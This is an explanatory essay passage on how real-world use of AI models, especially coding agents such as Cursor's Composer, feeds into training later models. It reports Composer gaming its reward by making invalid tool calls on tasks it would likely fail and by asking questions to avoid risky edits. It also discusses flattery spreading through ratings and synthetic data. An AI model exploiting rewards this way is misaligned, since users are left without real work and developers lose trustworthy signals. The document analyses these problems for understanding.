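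Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found that 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests carried a coding agent's mark by the end of November 2026. Claude Code alone accounted for 16.9%, although it leaves a mark by default and some rivals don't. Amplifying also examined 268 merged agent pull requests in larger or company-owned projects and found that 56% had no human reviewer besides the author. Merging is therefore a weaker sign of quality than it seems, and a model trained on all merged code would learn some mistakes that nobody had checked for.

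Most of what businesses write with agents probably stays in private repositories, where crawlers can't reach it. The published part is still useful for training because much of it can be tested, which lets developers select what works. That kind of selection mattered more than quantity in the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues.

### Companies that train on their own users

Many businesses use a model through another company's application. The model's supplier promises the application company not to train on its API traffic, but that promise doesn't cover what the application company does with its own records. The application company's terms with a customer determine whether it may train on that customer's activity.

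Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has described such a loop in detail. Programmers using the editor can choose Claude models, GPT models or the company's own model, Composer. Cursor apparently built a version of Composer on Kimi, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, according to a statement quoted on Hacker News. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company then trains Composer on people's reactions to it.

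Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people using the current checkpoint. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the result on its own benchmarks. If there is no serious regression, it releases the new checkpoint to people who use Auto. Because the cycle takes only about five hours, nearly all the data comes from the version Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour too far.

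In a trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3% less time. These gains are modest, but they come from real users, and the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of deployment data than Microsoft's comparison of unrelated models did. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings on an index of coding agents. It is unclear how much training on live use contributed to that result.

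Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. In a hypothetical case where success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

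The other flaw was harder to notice. Cursor based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking another one, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta had the opposite problem because its predictor of thumbs-up ratings undervalued clarifying questions. Whether a reward favors questions too much or too little evidently depends on how the company converts reactions into a score.

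Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who want working code will object when they don't get it. This argument works well for faults that a programmer notices within the hour or so that feedback usually takes, but it is weaker for a security hole that nobody finds for months, or for flattery that people enjoy. It also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it failed to do in both of their examples.

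Cursor's loop also comes closer than the earlier cases to conditions in which training could reward influence on later versions, because it keeps updating one line of models on data from that line's own users. It can make more than 30 updates in a week, so selection can act many times. However, Jackson and colleagues report no such influence. Both exploits earned reward within a single task, and an incentive to shape future users would need a benefit that lasted across tasks.

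How much business use enters this loop is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether it includes data from company accounts or from people who have turned on Cursor's privacy setting. If Cursor leaves both out, only part of its usage is eligible for training, as in the consumer loops at larger companies. They are, however, exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which would require training on those organisations' interactions.

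Even with business accounts included, this loop mainly affects later versions of Composer. It affects Claude or GPT only if people publish code that Composer wrote and the other companies train on it, or if staff at those companies respond to what a competitor's model does better.

### What staff pass on

An AI company can also use feedback from business customers to improve later models without training on their data. An insurer might tell its account manager at the AI company that a model keeps misreading handwritten claim forms. The account manager tells a researcher, who commissions 500 imitation forms with correct answers, and the company trains the next version on them.

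OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows that the last step is routine. OpenAI and its vendors create training data for a wide variety of tasks, and the company hired experienced professionals to produce examples of real knowledge work. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the tasks. It would be surprising if the people who plan training ignored customers' complaints and statistics on business use, but the link from those statistics to particular training tasks is an inference.

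Staff also decide which version to release. Cursor's main test for a checkpoint was whether its own developers would choose to use it every day, according to ZenML's summary of a talk on the company's methods. When API customers share data with OpenAI, the company uses it to train models, measure their quality and design future evaluations. A customer's conversations can therefore help determine which candidate OpenAI releases, even if they aren't in any candidate's training data.

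Choosing among finished models passes on very little information. Picking one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits, since 2³ = 8, whereas a single stored conversation can contain thousands of words. But the choice selects all of a candidate's behaviours together. If business customers in a trial prefer the candidate that completes more invoices, they also get its tone and its habit of guessing when a figure is missing, though nobody may have meant to select either.

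When people write the new tasks, they can correct a problem without copying the old model's answers, so accidental drift is less likely. They can also refuse a request that would make the model worse. However, they see only failures that someone reports or that show up in statistics. A customer who pays millions of dollars a year will probably get more attention than a thousand small ones, so commercial importance may work as another unstated reward.

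### Employees' sessions and synthetic data

Later models can also learn from use that doesn't involve customers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 may have learned from employees' use of unreleased models. When an engineer asks an internal model to repair a large program, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the exchange produces the kind of long technical record that is scarce when business customers' data is excluded from training.

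An AI company's own employees can partly replace business customers as a source of such records. They work inside a real company, can explain in detail what went wrong, and may let their employer use sessions that a customer would keep private. But they are a small group whose work is unusual. Engineers at an AI company probably write much more machine-learning code than insurance correspondence, and they are better than most people at prompting models. A later model could therefore become very good at their work while improving little at other kinds of work.

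Developers can also use models to generate synthetic training data, which requires no users. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialised internal and third-party models to produce examples for purposes such as coding, reasoning and safety. Anthropic likewise used some of its own unreleased models to generate training data for Claude Opus 5. Both new models learned directly from material that older models wrote, so the experiments on recursive training and subliminal learning apply to synthetic data as much as to stored chats.

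Neither source is a deployment loop through customers, because what customers do with a released model doesn't determine what an employee asks for or what a developer generates. But both can prolong an influence that began with customers. If ChatGPT users' ratings made GPT-5.5 slightly more flattering, synthetic examples generated by GPT-5.5 could pass some of that flattery to GPT-6 Astra, even if OpenAI had deleted the original chats. Likewise, an organisation that withdraws from data sharing stops making new contributions but can't remove what an earlier model has already learned and written into the next model's training data.
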